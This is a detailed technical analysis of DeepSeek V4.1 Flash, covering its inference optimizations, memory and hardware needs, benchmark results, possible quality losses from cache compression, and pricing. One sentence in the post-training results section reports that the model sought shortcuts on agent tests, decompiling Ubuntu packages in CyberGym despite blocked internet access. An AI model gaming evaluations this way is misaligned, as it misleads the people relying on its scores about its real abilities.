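Cheng and colleagues compared DSpark on DeepSeek's live traffic with MTP-1, an earlier method that drafted one token at a time. With V4-Flash, DSpark delivered each user's output 60% to 85% faster at the same total throughput. When the service had to guarantee each user 80 tokens per second, total throughput was 51% higher. At 120 tokens per second the gain was nominally 661%, but MTP-1 could serve very few users at that speed, so Cheng and colleagues don't treat the figure as a typical speedup. With fewer than about 200 simultaneous requests,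 the main model processed roughly four to six tokens per request in each pass, and fewer when the server was busier.

These results are for V4. DSpark doesn't give V4.1 Flash an advantage over V4-Flash, because DeepSeek switched V4 to DSpark two weeks after the April preview, and V4-Flash used it for months before V4.1 Flash replaced it.

DSpark also increases computation because the main model processes draft tokens that it then rejects. Benchmark settings in vLLM's guide to V4.1 Flash assume an average of 3.51 output tokens per cycle. If the main model checks all five drafts, it processes six tokens to produce those 3.51, about 1.7 times as much work per output token as ordinary decoding. The draft model adds its own computation, even if the main model rejects every draft. DeepSeek's curve shows the computation for a single token and doesn't include this overhead.

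### Single-Pass mHC halves one kind of memory traffic

Between layers, a GPU also has to move the numbers that represent each token. V4 increased this traffic with a technique called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). Most language models carry one list of numbers per token from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to the list. With mHC, V4 carries four lists. The attention step and the feed-forward step of each layer both update them as follows:

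Xₗ₊₁ = Bₗ Xₗ + Cₗ Fₗ(Aₗ Xₗ)

X holds the four lists, and F is the attention or feed-forward step. A mixes the four lists into one input for F, C distributes F's output among the lists, and B mixes the lists with one another. The model computes A, B and C from the current lists.

This order of work makes the GPU read the same data repeatedly. In V4.1 Flash, the four lists contain 4 × 5,120 = 20,480 numbers, which the GPU processes in pieces. It has to go through every piece of Xₗ to finish computing Aₗ. Only then can it mix the lists, so it has to fetch every piece from memory again.

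Single-Pass mHC uses the mixing coefficients from the previous step instead:

Xₗ₊₁ = Bₗ Xₗ + Cₗ Fₗ(Aₗ₋₁ Xₗ)

The GPU now has the coefficients before it starts producing Xₗ. As soon as a piece of Xₗ is ready, the GPU can mix it into the input for F and use it to compute the next coefficients, so the GPU reads and writes each piece only once.

For n lists of d numbers each, V4's implementation moved (4n + 4)d numbers per step, while the new one moves (2n + 2)d. At V4.1 Flash's sizes, this reduces the total from 102,400 numbers to 51,200. Combining the operations without changing the coefficients would have reduced it only to (3n + 2)d, or 71,680. DeepSeek reports that using the older coefficients causes a negligible loss of performance.

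V4.1 Flash has 80 of these steps, two in each layer. At two bytes per number, the change saves about 8 MB of memory traffic per token. That saving hardly matters for a single request, where the GPU reads roughly 12 GB of weights for each token. It matters more in large batches and in prefill, because tokens can share the weight reads but not this traffic.

### Fewer programs per layer

A GPU runs a model as a sequence of small programs called kernels. Each kernel takes time to start and usually writes its results to memory for the next one to read. This overhead is especially noticeable in decode, where each kernel has little work to do.

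DeepSeek combined many of these kernels, so each of V4.1 Flash's 30 Reuse layers runs only 11 in decode and 15 in prefill. One kernel rotates the position-dependent numbers, runs attention, reverses the rotation on the output and converts the result to another number format. DeepSeek doesn't give a kernel count for V4-Flash or say how much time the combined kernels save. For V4, it reported that a single kernel that handled both the experts and communication between GPUs ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as separate kernels in general use.

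LMSYS notes that a combined kernel must round numbers at the same points as the separate kernels did, even if it no longer writes those numbers to memory. Otherwise, its results would differ from theirs.

Kernels can be combined further for small batches. vLLM's guide describes a version for AMD's MI355X GPU that needs only two kernel launches per layer and works for up to eight simultaneous requests with five draft tokens each. Larger batches use the regular kernels, so a busier server benefits less.

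### When an output token takes more computation than before

These savings don't depend on context length, and none of them reduces the work of multiplying by the weights. That work increased when DeepSeek raised the number of active parameters per output token from 13 billion to 16 billion.

V4.1 Flash therefore does more computation per output token than V4-Flash in a short context. By the estimate above, it does 26% more at 4,096 tokens and 18% more at 32,700. The two models are about equal at 115,000 tokens. V4.1 Flash does about 5% less at 142,000 tokens, the median input in the AgentX benchmark, and 58% less at the maximum length.

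## Does V4.1 Flash need less memory overall, and what hardware does it run on?

V4.1 Flash needs less memory than V4-Flash only on a server that holds tens of millions of tokens of context at once. With less context, its larger weights add more memory than its smaller cache saves. Someone who runs the model alone needs nearly twice as much GPU memory as with V4-Flash, and about three times as much memory in total.

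### How large the two models are

The weights of the older model, V4-Flash, take up about 167 GB, including about 7 GB for the DSpark draft module, according to vLLM's serving guide, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash*. The experts are in FP4 and the other weights in FP8.

V4.1 Flash's 511 GB of weights break down as follows, converted from the sizes that vLLM gives in GiB:

| Component | Format | Size |
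|---|---|---|
| Experts, including those of the draft module | FP4 | 279 GB |
| Engram tables | FP8 | 197 GB |
| Scaling factors | One byte each | 24 GB |
| Attention, other projections and routers | FP8 | 7 GB |
| Token embeddings, output layer and normalization | Mostly BF16 | 4 GB |

Including its scaling factors, Engram takes up about 203 GB. It has about a quarter of the model's parameters but takes up 40% of the space, because it is stored in FP8 and the experts are stored in FP4. The rest of the model takes up 308 GB, 1.8 times as much as V4-Flash.

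### Why Engram doesn't need GPU memory

Engram gives the model stored information about short sequences of tokens. For each token, the model takes the last two, three and four tokens up to that point. A hash function turns each sequence into a row number for each of eight tables. Each sequence length has its own eight tables, so there are 24 in total. The model reads one row of 256 numbers from each table, and a learned gate controls how much of the result the model adds to the token's own numbers.

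This happens in layers 2 and 15, and each of the two layers has its own 24 tables. With about 16 million rows per table, the total matches the published size:

2 × 24 × 16 million × 256 ≈ 197 billion numbers

Each token uses only 48 rows, or about 12 KB. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the service can work them out for a whole prompt before the model starts, and for each output token as soon as the model has chosen it. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the service fetches the rows from host memory in the background and transfers those for layer 2 while the model computes layer 1.

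Experts are much harder to move out of GPU memory. The router picks them using numbers the model has only just computed, so the service can't fetch them early. Each expert has 3 × 5,120 × 2,304 weights, or about 18 MB in FP4. Reading one expert from host memory moves more than a thousand times as much data as reading all 48 Engram rows.

Keeping the Engram tables in host memory doesn't change the model's output, but it uses about 200 GB of host memory on each server. When DeepSeek generates text for reinforcement learning, it keeps the tables in GPU memory instead, because the host could otherwise run out of memory.

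### How many tokens it takes to break even

Each token of context takes about 2,624 fewer bytes of global KV than with V4-Flash (3,514 − 890). With Engram in host memory, V4.1 Flash needs 141 GB more HBM for weights than V4-Flash does. The break-even point is therefore:

141 billion bytes ÷ 2,624 bytes per token ≈ 54 million tokens

The result is much higher if Engram stays in HBM, and the same higher figure applies if the operator also counts host memory.

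| | Engram in host memory | Engram in HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Additional HBM for weights | 141 GB | 344 GB |
| Tokens needed to break even | 54 million | 131 million |
| The same in requests of 32,700 tokens | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| The same in conversations of maximum length | 51 | 125 |
| HBM for weights and global KV at that point | 356 GB | 628 GB |

The last row also shows that V4-Flash can hold more context than V4.1 Flash on a server with less than 356 GB for weights and global KV. With 500 GB, V4.1 Flash can hold about 216 million tokens and V4-Flash about 95 million.

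These figures assume that the server stores each conversation's cache once. Many servers use tensor parallelism, which splits every layer's weights among the GPUs. Each GPU then needs its own copy of the cache, because all of a layer's query heads read the same entries. A smaller cache therefore saves memory on every GPU, and with four GPUs the break-even point falls to about 13 million tokens.

The serving software can also raise the 54 million figure. vLLM needed roughly 2,070 bytes per token on H200 GPUs. At that rate, V4.1 Flash would save only about 1,440 bytes per token, and the figure would rise to nearly 100 million.

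### Why a small private deployment loses

One conversation at the maximum length needs about 2.8 GB less cache, which is 2% of the additional 141 GB. The DGX Station, an Nvidia desktop machine with a single GB300 chip, has 252 GB of HBM and 496 GB of host memory. V4-Flash fits entirely in the HBM and leaves about 85 GB for the software's working memory and a cache of perhaps 20 million tokens.

V4.1 Flash doesn't fit. The setup in vLLM's guide moves Engram and another 64 GB of experts to host memory, and the remaining HBM holds about 3.1 million tokens. It produced these speeds when writing prose:

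| Simultaneous requests | Output tokens per second, all requests together |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 4 | 168 |
| 8 | 302 |
| 12 | 378 |
| 16 | 416–423 |

That is fast enough for one person or a small team, but with 16 users, each gets only about 26 tokens per second. Moving another 11 GB of experts to host memory makes room for more long conversations but slows a single request by about 10%.

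Cheaper machines can run V4-Flash but not V4.1 Flash. vLLM has settings for running V4-Flash on two DGX Sparks, small computers with 128 GB of memory each, but V4.1 Flash's weights are twice as large as the two computers' combined memory.

On ordinary servers, V4.1 Flash needs at least two large GPUs. vLLM gives settings for these, among others:

| GPUs | HBM per GPU | How the model fits |
|---|---|---|
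| 2 AMD MI355X | 288 GB | With Engram in host memory |
| 4 AMD MI325X | 256 GB | With Engram in host memory; two GPUs also work but leave little room for the cache |
| 4 AMD MI300X | 192 GB | With Engram in host memory; a test with two GPUs ended up about 14.5 GB short |
| 4 Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | With Engram in host memory |
| 4 Nvidia GB200 | 192 GB | With all weights in HBM |

V4-Flash ran on a single MI325X, though only with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens.

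The small cache leaves spare HBM that operators can use for speed. On four MI325X GPUs, vLLM can keep a second copy of some weights, arranged for faster decoding of small batches. This raises the memory used by weights from 106 GB to 183 GB per GPU, and the remaining memory still has room to cache about 11 million tokens.

### How large groups of GPUs share the weights

A provider with many GPUs can break even with far fewer tokens in memory by storing fewer copies of the experts. Suppose it has 128 GPUs. If it runs them as 16 separate servers, each server needs a full copy of the model. V4.1 Flash then takes up about 2.3 TB more HBM than V4-Flash, and the provider has to hold about 860 million tokens to break even. If all 128 GPUs form one group, each GPU stores only three of the 384 experts in each layer. The additional weights then take up 141 GB across the group, or 1.1 GB per GPU, and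 the group breaks even at 54 million tokens, or about 420,000 per GPU.

This arrangement, called expert parallelism, splits only the experts across GPUs. Each GPU typically handles its own requests and keeps its own copy of the attention weights. For V4.1 Flash, the weights outside the experts and Engram take up about 12 GB. V4-Flash also needs such copies, so only the difference in size between the two models' copies affects the break-even point. Each extra gigabyte V4.1 Flash needs per GPU raises that point by about 380,000 tokens per GPU.

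A large group also needs many users to keep it busy. Each token goes to 6 of the 384 experts, so a step of 64 tokens gives each expert one token on average. To give each expert 100 tokens, the group has to process 6,400 per step. With DSpark checking up to six tokens per request, that takes more than a thousand simultaneous requests.

SemiAnalysis has tested the model at that scale in InferenceX, its public benchmark of serving systems, using the AgentX coding sessions. vLLM lists the settings. The largest test on B300 GPUs had 3,584 clients and used 18 GPUs, ten for prefill and eight for decode. The decode group could run up to 168 requests per GPU at once, or 1,344 in all. At AgentX's median input of 142,000 tokens, that many requests would hold about 190 million tokens, more than three times the break-even point for the group's copy of the weights.

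The result for all 18 GPUs is less certain. The prefill GPUs worked in pairs, and each pair needed its own copy of the weights. With six copies in total, the system would have to hold about 320 million tokens to break even. Whether it did depends on how much context the prefill GPUs also kept in HBM.

The largest test on GB300 GPUs served 10,888 clients with 32 GPUs for prefill and 32 for decode. The decode GPUs kept Engram in HBM, where it took only about 6 GB per GPU when spread across all 32. They also stored 32 extra expert copies in each layer so that popular experts wouldn't slow down the rest.

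### How DeepSeek arranges its own machines

DeepSeek runs vision encoding, prefill and decode on separate machines and can add capacity to each independently. In *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 describes the layout DeepSeek disclosed in October 2026. Ordinary machines with eight cards (GPUs or similar chips) handle prefill, and groups of 64 to 128 closely linked cards handle decode. The system automatically adjusts the ratio between the two as traffic changes.

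The smaller cache helps prefill less than decode, so most of the HBM saving is likely to be on the decode cards. Each eight-card prefill machine would need its own copy of the weights, which would take up about 18 GB more per card than V4-Flash's. It can also pass a request's cache to the decode cards as soon as it has processed the prompt, so it doesn't have to keep the cache while the response is generated.

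DeepSeek stores the global KV on a separate storage cluster of about 100 PiB, and keeps it for three days for agents and seven days for chatbots. Window snapshots last about 180 seconds, and the service has to rebuild fewer than 2% of the windows it needs.

One cluster processes 155 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). If 97.2% of those tokens are cache hits, the rate DeepSeek later reported for its Huawei machines, and all the hits come from the storage cluster, the storage cluster has to deliver about 1.6 TB per second on average. With V4-Flash's global KV, it would need to deliver about 6.1 TB per second, more than half of its peak read speed of 11 TB per second, which would leave less room for busy hours.

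In the release announcement, DeepSeek invited operators planning a deployment with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch. An operator of that size can spread each copy of the experts across many GPUs and keep saved caches for days, while a company with one server can do neither.

### Live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950

DeepSeek also serves V4.1 Flash on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. On 20 October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the program that runs its models, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported. On 1 December it added the production code for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

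DeepSeek published figures from two hours of operation. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and for half of them the first output token arrived within 277 milliseconds. Each request's output then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. The wait was short largely because 97.2% of input tokens were already in the cache, which left about 2,800 new tokens to process in the average request.

DeepSeek compared the Ascend cards with an unnamed rival product. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026), an article on a Hungarian hardware site, gives these figures:

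| | Ascend | Rival | Ascend ÷ rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input tokens per second per card, at full load | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Output tokens per second per card, at full load | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Median wait for the first output token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 135% |
| Revenue per card per hour at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

赵 (2026) suspects in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, a 21st Century Business Herald newspaper article, that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. DeepInfer's hardware requirements list Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and DeepSeek's attention software runs about three times as fast on a B200 as on an Ascend 950, which is close to the gap in the table. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's head, told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind.

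凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives a much larger figure for the same throughput, 929,600 input tokens per second per Ascend card, because it counts cache hits. Only 26,030 of those tokens (2.8%) are new.

A rough calculation from the Ascend figures puts DeepSeek past the break-even point, so its decode cards need less memory than before. Each card produces 7,409 output tokens per second, or 138 per request, so it handles about 54 requests at once. With 98,000 tokens each, these requests need about 4.7 GB of global KV, compared with 18.6 GB for V4-Flash, a saving of nearly 14 GB per card. In a group of 128 cards, the additional expert weights take up about 1 GB per card. Copies of attention weights add at most 12 GB, even if V4-Flash needed none, so the total increase is slightly smaller than the saving. On a single server, 54 requests would not have saved enough memory to offset the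 larger weights.

Older Ascend servers may be too small for the new model. vLLM records a run of V4-Flash with 8-bit weights on eight Ascend 910B4 cards, each with 64 GB of memory. At that precision, the main network of V4.1 Flash would need more than 550 GB, but the eight cards have only 512 GB in total.

The code DeepSeek released is under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence and includes a scheduler that prepares the next batch while the chip is still working on the current one. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, says in Science and Technology Daily (科技日报)'s *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that DeepSeek had not fully released the distributed KV cache, the coordination of prefill and decode, or the load balancing between copies of the model. 卜 attributes similar gaps in the October release to how closely those parts depend on DeepSeek's internal systems. Operators who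 want the savings on disk as well as in HBM therefore have to build their own storage system or use another program's.

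## What does the compression cost in quality?

V4.1 Flash scores higher than V4-Flash on most tests, and much higher on agent work. But we can't tell from these scores whether the compression reduces quality, because DeepSeek also made the model larger and trained it for longer, and it hasn't published results for the same model without the compression. On the evidence so far, a large loss of quality looks unlikely, but a small one is quite possible, especially in very long texts.

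### How the base models compare

A base model is what a developer has after pre-training, before it teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares three base models under the same settings. These are ten of the 16 text tests:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 46.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
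| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 56.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
| LongBench-V2 (questions about long texts) | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

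V4.1 Flash beats V4-Flash on 11 of the 16 tests, ties on one and loses on four. Three of the losses are smaller than one point, and the fourth, on MGSM, is larger. DeepSeek calls the new model "fully on par" with its predecessors, which is generous in the case of V4-Pro. V4.1 Flash trails V4-Pro on 12 of the 16 tests, on half of them by more than two points, but it has only about a third as many parameters as V4-Pro.

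The drop on MGSM probably has little to do with the cache, because V4.1 Flash improved on GSM8K, which has the same kind of problems in English and the same number of worked examples in the prompt. The cause is more likely related to language. For example, DeepSeek removed low-quality machine-translated text from the training data, though it doesn't connect this with the score. SimpleQA Verified isn't a useful test of the cache either, because it mainly measures which facts a model has stored in its weights.

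The most worrying result is on LongBench-V2. V4-Pro leads V4-Flash by more than four points on eight of the 16 tests. V4.1 Flash closed at least a third of that gap on seven of the eight, but only 7% of it on LongBench-V2. LongBench-V2 is also the only one of the 16 tests designed around long inputs, so we would expect this pattern if compression had cancelled some of the gain from a bigger model.

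This evidence is weak, though. LongBench-V2 has 503 questions, so half a point is two or three questions, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Two more points for V4.1 Flash would have closed more than a third of the gap here too. V4-Pro also uses three times as many parameters per output token, which may help more with long documents than with short programming problems.

The base scores also omit part of the compression's effect, because DeepSeek introduced the shared candidate pool and the FP4 format for main entries only in post-training. The scores therefore mostly reflect the encoder-decoder split and the sharing of entries between layers.

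DeepSeek also measured how well the three base models predict text from its internal documents, private code and academic material. V4.1 Flash had the lowest error on every set, and DeepSeek reports an improvement of 5% to 10%. Private text is less likely than a public benchmark to have leaked into the training data, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

### Results after post-training

The finished models differ much more than the base models do, especially as agents. DeepSeek ran these tests at maximum reasoning effort:

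| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.9 | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions only | 37.8 | 42.7 | 39.1 |
| MathArena Apex (hard competition mathematics) | 58.6 | 65.3 | 65.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 54.4 | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 82.7 | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder, often scientific tasks) | 7.0 | 12.4 | 31.2 |
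| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 37.7 | 43.2 | 54.8 |

V4.1 Flash beats V4-Flash on every test that DeepSeek reports for both. V4-Pro still scores higher than V4.1 Flash on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which depend heavily on expert knowledge.

The agent results are indirect evidence of how well the cache preserves information. An agent has to find earlier instructions, file contents and error messages in a growing history, and DeepSeek gave the coding agents a context of a million tokens. In reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, raising the maximum context to a million tokens also improved scores on very long tasks such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0. Some of that gain may come from having room to keep working, but a model that regularly lost track of its history would be unlikely to do this well.

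These results don't rule out a loss of a few points from compression. With the same weights, V4.1 Flash solved between 65.5% and 74.2% of the DeepSWE tasks depending on which agent program ran it, and the headline figure comes from the best of the eight setups. Lowering the reasoning effort setting from 100 to 25 has about as large an effect, reducing the score to 66.0%.

Some agent scores may also be too high for reasons unrelated to memory. DeepSeek blocked internet access and deleted files that might contain solutions, but still saw the model look for shortcuts. In CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, the model decompiled core Ubuntu packages to find them.

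### Why these comparisons can't isolate the compression

To measure what compression costs, DeepSeek would have to compare two models that differ in nothing else. V4-Flash and V4.1 Flash differ in almost everything:

| | V4-Flash | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the main network | 284 billion | 552 billion |
| Active parameters per output token | 13 billion | 16 billion |
| Engram lookup memory | None | 196 billion parameters |
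| Pre-training data | More than 32 trillion tokens | 45 trillion tokens |
| Images in pre-training | No | Yes |

DeepSeek's model card lists the figure for V4-Flash's training data. DeepSeek also cleaned its data differently, added newer code and changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Any of these changes could have raised the scores enough to offset a loss from the smaller cache.

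Post-training also differed. DeepSeek built far more practice tasks and ran reinforcement learning on a larger scale, though it used no new algorithms. It attributes essentially all of the gains from post-training to better tasks and environments, so the jump on DeepSWE from 54.4 to 74.2 mostly reflects training data.

V4-Flash's scores have risen without a change in architecture. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, compared the July update of V4-Flash with the April preview. The score rose by 9 points to 17% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and by 3 points to 66% on the company's long-context reasoning test. Both versions had the same cache layout, so a three-point change on a long-context test is very weak evidence about the effect of compression.

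A clean experiment would also be expensive, because DeepSeek would have to train an uncompressed version of V4.1 Flash. None exists from any stage of training, since the model used sparse attention from the start, whereas V4-Flash used full attention for its first trillion tokens. DeepSeek could run the experiment at a smaller scale, as Gao and colleagues did with HySparse. Their good result doesn't carry over to V4.1 Flash as a whole, because HySparse doesn't use FP4 entries, a candidate pool or approximate replay.

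### Where DeepSeek reports little or no loss

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the effect of most of its approximations in a word or two. It refers to experiments but prints no scores with and without the change for any of these:

| Change | Effect on quality, according to DeepSeek | When the model learned to work with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder split | Comparable to the baseline | Pre-training |
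| Sharing entries and selections between layers | No separate assessment | Pre-training |
| Single-Pass mHC (older mixing coefficients) | Negligible loss | Pre-training |
| Main entries in FP4 | Marginal loss | Post-training |
| Shared candidate pool | No separate assessment | Post-training |
| Decoder replay of 128 tokens | Negligible loss | Post-training |
| Encoder replay of 128 tokens | Barely any loss | Not stated |

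These assessments may well be right. DeepSeek has an interest in knowing whether its production service gives worse answers, and it reports some findings that count against its own choices, such as that rounding entries before rotating them is slightly more accurate. But readers can't judge a "negligible" loss without knowing which test was used, how long the texts were and how many questions it included. Losses that are each too small to notice can also add up, and DeepSeek doesn't report a test with all of the approximations turned off together.

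The changes in the last four rows are the easiest to check, because testing them doesn't require training a new model. For instance, vLLM has a setting that turns bounded replay off, so anyone with enough GPUs could run the same questions with and without it. A developer could also compare main entries in FP4 with entries in FP8. That comparison would probably understate the loss from FP4, because the model's weights have already adapted to it. A model trained without FP4 might do better than V4.1 Flash does with either format.

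Benchmarks run on other companies' servers may not test the model as DeepSeek serves it. If vLLM's FP8 cache setting for Blackwell GPUs applies to the main cache entries, a good score on a server using that setting doesn't show whether rounding those entries to four bits hurts quality.

### How each approximation could fail

The indexer can miss an entry that the model needs. Attention reads the 512 highest-ranked entries and ignores the rest, so an entry in 513th place contributes nothing. The layers that reuse the selection miss it too, so the entry can be lost to up to six layers in a row in the encoder and up to four in the decoder. Unlike V4-Flash, the model has no HCA layers to fall back on.

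The compression is most likely to hurt answers that depend on many scattered details. Suppose someone asks how often a server log of 800,000 tokens reports a certain error, and the error occurs 3,000 times. The decoder's five selections contain at most 2,560 tokens in total, so the model can't directly use every occurrence when generating any single output token. Finding one distinctive password in the same log would be much easier.

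The model can get around this limit in two ways. Each stored entry contains information the encoder gathered from earlier text, so a late entry may hold part of the count. The model also makes new selections for every token it writes, so it can work through a long text step by step while it reasons.

The candidate pool can leave out the right entry even when a later indexer would have ranked it first. Layer 21 selects the 16,384 positions that the decoder's other four indexers may search. Suppose a user asks where a report's author was born. Layer 21 may find the report and the author's name. A later layer could then use the name to look for a biography elsewhere in the text, but the biography may be missing from the pool because it didn't match layer 21's query. If the model first writes the name, layer 21 can search for it when processing the next token. This failure is therefore more likely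 when the model answers immediately than when it reasons first.

The pool leaves nothing out of a text of up to 16,384 tokens, so tests on documents within that length can't reveal a problem with it.

Rounding causes more diffuse errors. Each main entry serves as both key and value, so rounding changes both how well the entry matches a query and what the model reads from it. Nearly identical passages, such as two account numbers that differ in one digit, may become harder to tell apart. Sharing entries could make this worse, because all 20 decoder layers in V4.1 Flash read the same entry with the same error. In V4-Flash, every layer had its own entries, so rounding errors in different layers could partly cancel out. Training with simulated rounding should reduce the damage, but it can't restore numbers that were rounded to zero.

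A cache hit can change the model's state because the replayed tokens lack some of their local context. For example, suppose the saved text ends in the middle of a long table, 200 tokens after the column headings. With exact replay, information from the headings would have passed from token to token through the sliding windows, but with bounded replay it reaches the last rows only if an indexer selects the right global entries.

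Decoder replay is part of every request, so any systematic damage from it should show up in ordinary benchmarks, provided testers leave it on. DeepSeek reports that encoder replay is infrequent on its own service. It is also harder to test, because a benchmark that sends each question once never resumes an old conversation. The model used Single-Pass mHC throughout training, so any harm from it would make the model slightly weaker in general rather than cause occasional failures.

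### What DeepSeek concedes

DeepSeek writes that the new architecture creates "robustness boundaries that have yet to be fully characterized". It says that selection errors in CSA2 and the approximate states from bounded replay could make answers worse in cases it hasn't tested. It also says that its internal tests covered a diverse range of cases and found no systematic degradation. It plans more stress tests of long-context retrieval and of conversations that resume from a saved cache.

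The word "systematic" does not rule out rare failures, which are hard to see in averages. Suppose a selection error spoils one round in 200. The score on a benchmark with one question per request would fall by half a percentage point. A coding agent that works for 157 rounds, the average in Wu and colleagues' data, would have about a 54% chance of at least one error per run. Many of these errors would be harmless because an agent that misremembers a file can open it again, but it may not notice that it has forgotten an instruction not to touch a certain folder.

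*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives no retrieval scores for the finished model, although retrieval would be the most direct test of the compression. DeepSeek did report V4's scores on one such test, MRCR, which asks a model to repeat one particular passage from a long conversation that contains several similar ones. V4-Pro scored 83.5 at a million tokens, against 92.9 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to *DeepSeek V4*, an online summary of that model's benchmarks. For V4.1 Flash, scores at several context lengths would be particularly useful, because a drop that starts just above 16,384 tokens would suggest that the candidate pool is the cause.

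### Independent tests

The best outside evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, which tested V4.1 Flash and the August version of V4-Pro with the same edition of its Intelligence Index, a combined score from ten tests. The results for V4.1 Flash are in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, and those for V4-Pro in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Gemini 3.7 Flash (high)*:

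| Test | V4-Pro | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 36 | 40 |
| AA-LCR v1.1 (reasoning over long texts) | 80% | 84% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 14% | 27% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 57% | 69% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41% | 39% |
| CritPt | 18% | 14% |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge, with a penalty for wrong answers) | 1 | −5 |

The long-context result is encouraging. V4.1 Flash scored four points higher than V4-Pro, which by the earlier estimate stores over five times as many bytes per token. V4.1 Flash also scored above xAI's Grok 4.5 (79%) and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash (82%). Given these scores, severe damage to the model's use of long texts seems unlikely, and the base model's poor LongBench-V2 result is less worrying.

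The AA-LCR comparison has the same limitation as the others, because V4.1 Flash is a newer model with different training. AA-LCR is also a single score, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes between 10,000 tokens and a million. V4-Flash would be a closer comparison, but its 66% score comes from an older version of the test.

V4.1 Flash also averaged 89,000 output tokens per task, compared with 55,000 for V4-Pro. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to search the context, so it may make up for some selection errors. If so, compression would partly result in longer output instead of lower accuracy. The tests can't show whether this happens.

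V4.1 Flash does worse than V4-Pro mainly in knowledge and physics. This is probably because V4-Pro is larger, with 1.6 trillion parameters, rather than because of compression, since these tests mostly use short questions that use little of the cache. Someone who switches from V4-Pro to V4.1 Flash is more likely to notice gaps in its knowledge than trouble with long documents.

### The October checkpoint

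On 17 October 2026 DeepSeek released new weights for V4.1 Flash. vLLM's guide describes them as a minor update with the same architecture, configuration and tokenizer, and now recommends them by default. It passes on these figures from DeepSeek:

| Test | September weights | October weights |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 42.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 36.8 | 42.6 |

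DeepSeek also reports shorter outputs, so the model didn't gain these points by writing more.

The September model scored 31.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Five weeks later, an updated model with the same cache layout scored 11 points higher, so the compressed architecture was not what limited the September score. The update also improved on Humanity's Last Exam, which suggests that a network of this size can learn more than the September model had.

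The gain doesn't show that compression leaves quality intact, because an uncompressed model might have gained as much or more from the same training. Neither test measures retrieval from long texts, and the figures don't show whether DeepSeek's changes made selection errors rarer.

Artificial Analysis has since given the October weights 33 points and V4-Pro 23. This ten-point lead isn't directly comparable with the four-point lead in September, because the scale has evidently changed. V4-Pro's score fell from 36 to 23 although the company lists the same August version both times. vLLM has not repeated its measurements with the October weights, including the test in which the model gave identical answers from a reloaded cache.

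## How do the savings lead to a price below one cent?

Only cached input, the part of a request that the service has already processed and saved, costs less than one cent per million tokens. On DeepSeek's own service, the off-peak price per million tokens is $0.003 (0.3 cents) for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. All three prices double at peak, which brings cached input to $0.006, as Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

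The smaller cache helps explain why DeepSeek could more than halve its cached-input rate in September 2026. But it can't be the reason the rate is below one cent, because DeepSeek charged $0.0028 for cached input on V4-Flash until August, even though that model needed about four times as much global KV per token.

### What each rate pays for

The three rates correspond roughly to three kinds of work:

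| Billing item | Off-peak, per million tokens | Peak | Main work behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.003 | $0.006 | Keeping global KV on SSD and loading it |
| New (uncached) input | $0.15 | $0.30 | Prefill, with about 8 billion active parameters per token |
| Output | $0.60 | $1.20 | Decode, with 16 billion active parameters per token |

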